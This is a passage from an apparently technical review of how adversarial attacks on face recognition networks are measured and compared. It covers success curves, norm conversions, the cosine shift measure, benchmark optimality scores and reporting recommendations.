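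Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no general limit to how often the ranking of two classifiers can reverse as the threshold changes. For any two lists of thresholds that share no values, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every threshold on the first list and the other is better at every threshold on the second. They do this by staggering the minimum perturbations that make each classifier fail. Suppose that classifier A fails on one picture at a perturbation of 0.5 and on two more at 2.5, while classifier B fails on two pictures at 1.5 and on two more at 3.5. A and B then have 1 and 0 failures at a threshold of 1, 1 and 2 at a threshold of 2, 3 and 2 at a threshold of 3, and 3 and 4 at a threshold of 4, so the better classifier changes at each step.

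Real curves are smoother, but the published results of Yang and colleagues imply that crossings occur in face recognition too. With no perturbation, their undefended ResNet50 makes fewer mistakes than their PGD-AT model, classifying 99.7% of pairs correctly compared with 91.3%. BIM dodging succeeds against the undefended model on half of the pairs at an L∞ limit of 1.59 grey levels, but needs a limit of 10.34 to succeed as often against the PGD-AT model. The two dodging curves must therefore cross below 1.59, unless nearly all of the PGD-AT model's mistakes on unaltered photos involve pairs of different people. In that case, the impersonation curves must cross instead.

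### Converting between norms

One paper may give an L∞ limit and another an RMSE limit. For a perturbation of M pixel values, the two measures satisfy:

RMSE ≤ L∞ norm ≤ √M × RMSE

For a crop of 112 × 112 pixels, √M is about 194. A perturbation with an L∞ norm of 8 grey levels can have an RMSE between 0.04 and 8. One with an RMSE of 4 can have an L∞ norm between 4 and 255, the largest possible change on the pixel scale.

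Every perturbation within an L∞ limit of 4 is also within an RMSE limit of 4, so the best possible attack under the RMSE limit succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack under the L∞ limit. An L∞ limit of 8 and an RMSE limit of 4, the pair that Yang and colleagues use in their transfer tests, can't be ranked this way because each limit allows perturbations that the other forbids.

A measured conversion factor can be much tighter than the bounds, but it holds only for similar models. Dividing Yang and colleagues' median L∞ minimum by their median RMSE minimum, for dodging with BIM, gives:

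| Models | L∞ median ÷ RMSE median |
|---|---|
| 15 undefended models | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Three defences that alter the photo first | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Six adversarially trained models | 3.9 to 5.7 |

Doubling the RMSE would estimate the L∞ norm well for the undefended models, but would underestimate it by a factor of two to three for the adversarially trained ones.

A result for linear classifiers suggests why. Risse and colleagues show that changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. A face network behaves roughly like a linear model for very small changes. If g is the list of rates at which its output changes with each pixel value, the factor between RMSE and L∞ is:

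√M × ‖g‖₂ ÷ ‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g

The factor is 1 if every pixel value has equal influence, and it grows as the influence concentrates in fewer values. The higher ratios for adversarially trained models would mean that these models depend more on a small part of the photo. This is an inference from the formula, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure it.

Because each model has its own conversion factor, changing the norm can change how two models rank. In Yang and colleagues' FGSM dodging results, random resizing and padding has a higher median than PGD-AT in RMSE (4.50 against 4.14) but a lower one in L∞ (8.00 against 12.94). With BIM, a stronger attack, PGD-AT has the higher median under both norms, so the reversal may be due more to FGSM than to the defences.

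### What counts as an equal budget

Even under one norm, "the same budget" can refer to the same mean limit or the same peak limit. When Parlayıcı and colleagues weighted the limits towards the face, their fine-grained attack beat an attack with a uniform limit of the same mean (16 grey levels) by 33 points. It was 3 points behind an attack with a uniform limit of the same peak (32 grey levels), which they tested in a separate run.

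Attacks with the same mean limit can also allow different RMSEs. If half the pixels may change by 32 and the others not at all, the mean limit is 16, but the RMSE can reach √(32² ÷ 2) ≈ 22.6, compared with at most 16 under a uniform limit of 16. Parlayıcı and colleagues state the difference in peaks, so readers can allow for it.

A fair comparison also has to account for how much computation each attack uses. TIP-IM used more computation than three gradient attacks when all four took 50 steps. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttackBench* that matching the number of steps is not enough to make a comparison fair, since one step may take one pass through the network or several. Their benchmark counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at a fixed total.

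An attack's strength also depends on the software library used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the benchmark's results, rates attacks for effectiveness on a scale of 0 to 100%. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers, one library's version of the APGD attack scores 90.9% and another's scores 26%. Two face recognition papers that list "PGD, ε = 8" as a baseline may therefore report results for attacks of quite different strength.

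### Why a gap between two success rates depends on ε

The gap between two success rates, in percentage points, varies with the perturbation limit. The table shows this for the drop in MI-FGSM's success rate from whole photos to aligned crops in the sweep by Parlayıcı and colleagues. The last column, interpolated from their figures, gives the limit at which whole photos would have the same success rate as aligned crops at the limit in the first column.

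| L∞ limit | Success, whole photos | Loss on aligned crops | Share of successes lost | Average cosine shift | Equivalent whole-photo limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 82.1% | −0.030 | – |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 points | 43.5% | −0.037 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 37.3% | −0.037 | 13.4 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 points | 23.8% | −0.034 | 17.0 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 points | 11.6% | −0.032 | 20.6 |
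| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 5.4% | −0.028 | 24.8 |

The loss in percentage points varies by a factor of 8.2, because few outcomes change when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The loss as a share of the original successes varies even more, by a factor of 15.2.

The effect on the similarity scores, measured by the cosine shift, is much steadier and varies by a factor of only 1.34. The last column is similarly steady for limits of 12 and above, where the attack on aligned crops needs a limit 1.2 to 1.3 times as large to reach the same success rate. Saying that the front end makes the attack need about a quarter more perturbation would describe the sweep better than quoting any single loss in percentage points.

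### The cosine shift

Parlayıcı and colleagues derive this measure so that the match threshold drops out. Let c be the cosine similarity between an altered photo and its original, and t the match threshold on the same scale. The margin t − c is positive when dodging succeeds. Using w for whole photos and a for aligned crops, the margin changes between the two front ends by:

(tₐ − cₐ) − (t_w − c_w) = (tₐ − t_w) − (cₐ − c_w)

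An unaltered photo has a similarity of 1 to itself with either front end, so its margin changes by tₐ − t_w. This part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves:

cosine shift = c_w − cₐ

A negative value means that the network matches the altered photo to its owner more closely on aligned crops than on whole photos, so the whole-photo test overstated the protection.

FaceNet's calibrated thresholds are 0.483 for whole photos and 0.467 for aligned crops. Consider a hypothetical attacked photo with a similarity of 0.47 when whole and 0.50 when cropped. The attack succeeds on the whole photo, where the similarity is 0.013 below the threshold, but fails on the crop, where it is 0.033 above. Of this 0.046 change in margin, 0.016 comes from the lower threshold and 0.030 from the higher cosine similarity. If the whole photo's similarity had been 0.20, the same increase in similarity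 would not have changed the outcome.

Cosine shift can show differences between attacks that success rates do not. On three newer networks, the success rates of MI-FGSM and the attack with per-pixel limits fall by similar amounts on aligned crops, 38.9 and 40.4 percentage points, but their average cosine shifts are −0.239 and −0.142. MI-FGSM has the larger shift without a larger drop in success rate because its rate has already fallen to 1.9% and can hardly fall further.

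An average shift can also hide differences between networks. For the attack with per-pixel limits on FFHQ, the average over the four standard networks is only −0.013. Without MobileFace, whose shift has the opposite sign, it is −0.063. The size of the shift also varies between runs. For MI-FGSM at a limit of 16, it is −0.037 in the sweep and −0.109 in the main test. Parlayıcı and colleagues warn readers to compare values only within each set of runs.

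A given shift in cosine similarity does not correspond to a fixed number of people protected, because that number depends on the match threshold and the population. Reporting the shift removes only the match threshold from the comparison. Two different attacks tested at ε = 8 and ε = 16 are still hard to compare, because a larger perturbation usually moves the similarity further.

### What the remedies cost

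Publishing the whole success curve solves most of these problems. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this for classifiers, so that the analysis would not depend on the choice of threshold and norm. But Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for a single threshold and only five examined the thresholds extensively.

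Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack reaches 100% success. With no limit, an impersonator could replace the photo with one of the victim, so a white-box attack that still fails at very large limits probably contains a mistake. Curves can also reveal a defence that researchers tuned to one threshold. In two of Risse and colleagues' examples, the curve bends close to the threshold used in training, which could mean that training pushed many minimum perturbations just above it.

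The main drawback of testing at several limits is the computing time. For the transfer tests in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, using six limits instead of one would mean computing 90 sets of altered photos instead of 15 for each attack, task and norm. That is a lot of computation, but it would be feasible for a paper with one new method and four target networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues published results at six limits for four networks.

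A curve from one attack also gives only a lower bound on what a better attack could do. Cinà and colleagues address this by taking the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found for each picture. They then score each attack by how close it comes to this combined result. For a model that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures, the score is equivalent to:

optimality = (ε₀ − attack's mean minimum) ÷ (ε₀ − combined mean minimum)

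Here ε₀ is the largest of the combined minima, and any minimum above ε₀ counts as ε₀. Suppose attack A has minima of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 on five photos, and attack B has 2, 2, 2, 4 and 12. The combined minima are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 12, and the scores are 0.92 for A and 0.97 for B. B scores higher even though only A succeeds at a limit of 1, so the score doesn't show that the two success-rate curves cross. A single photo that needs a much larger perturbation can also remove most of the difference between the scores. If the fifth photo needed a perturbation of 100 instead of 12 for both attacks, the scores would be 0.992 and 0.997.

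AttackBench covers 102 implementations of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. A face recognition version would need a fixed match threshold and separate scores for dodging and impersonation. It would also need a different design for transfer attacks, which don't use the target model's gradients.

The median minimum perturbation is easier to report than a curve of success rate against perturbation size, and it is the natural summary for attacks without a limit. Carlini and colleagues argue that such an attack should always have a success rate of 100%, so the perturbation size is what matters. But the median gives only the point where the curve crosses 50%. If another paper reports a success rate at ε = 8, a reader can tell only which side of 50% each attack is on at that limit. The median also doesn't exist for an attack that fails on more than half the photos. Adding the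 10th and 90th percentiles would show how steep the curve is without extra computation.

Comparing attacks at settings where people detect them equally often comes closest to what "imperceptible" is supposed to mean, but the existing data are too coarse for this. In Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues' results, when human accuracy is 55% or 56%, NES succeeds 91.6% of the time and Bandits 99.8%. SimBA has four settings with that human accuracy, and its success rate across them ranges from 40.6% to 91.8%. Reducing the margin of error from about 10 points to 3 would take about 11,700 answers for each setting of each attack, instead of 1,100.

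Publishing scores for individual photos is much easier. If a paper lists the minimum perturbation for each photo, readers can recalculate the success rate at a different ε, but not at a different match threshold, because the minima depend on that threshold. Similarity scores at one ε let them change only the match threshold. To change both, they need similarity scores for every photo at several values of ε. For 1,000 photos, six values of ε and four networks, that is 24,000 numbers, a small file for this field.

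### What a paper should report

- Success curves for dodging and impersonation separately, starting at zero perturbation and including the conventional limits.
- The median, 10th and 90th percentiles of the finished perturbations in both L∞ and RMSE, with failed attempts listed separately.
- The match threshold, the front end, and the false accept rate measured with that front end.
- The number of steps, restarts and queries, and the exact code used for every attack, including the baselines.
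- Similarity scores for each photo, network and limit, in a downloadable file.
- For any claim that people won't notice the attack, the share of altered photos that viewers caught and the share of clean photos they wrongly flagged.
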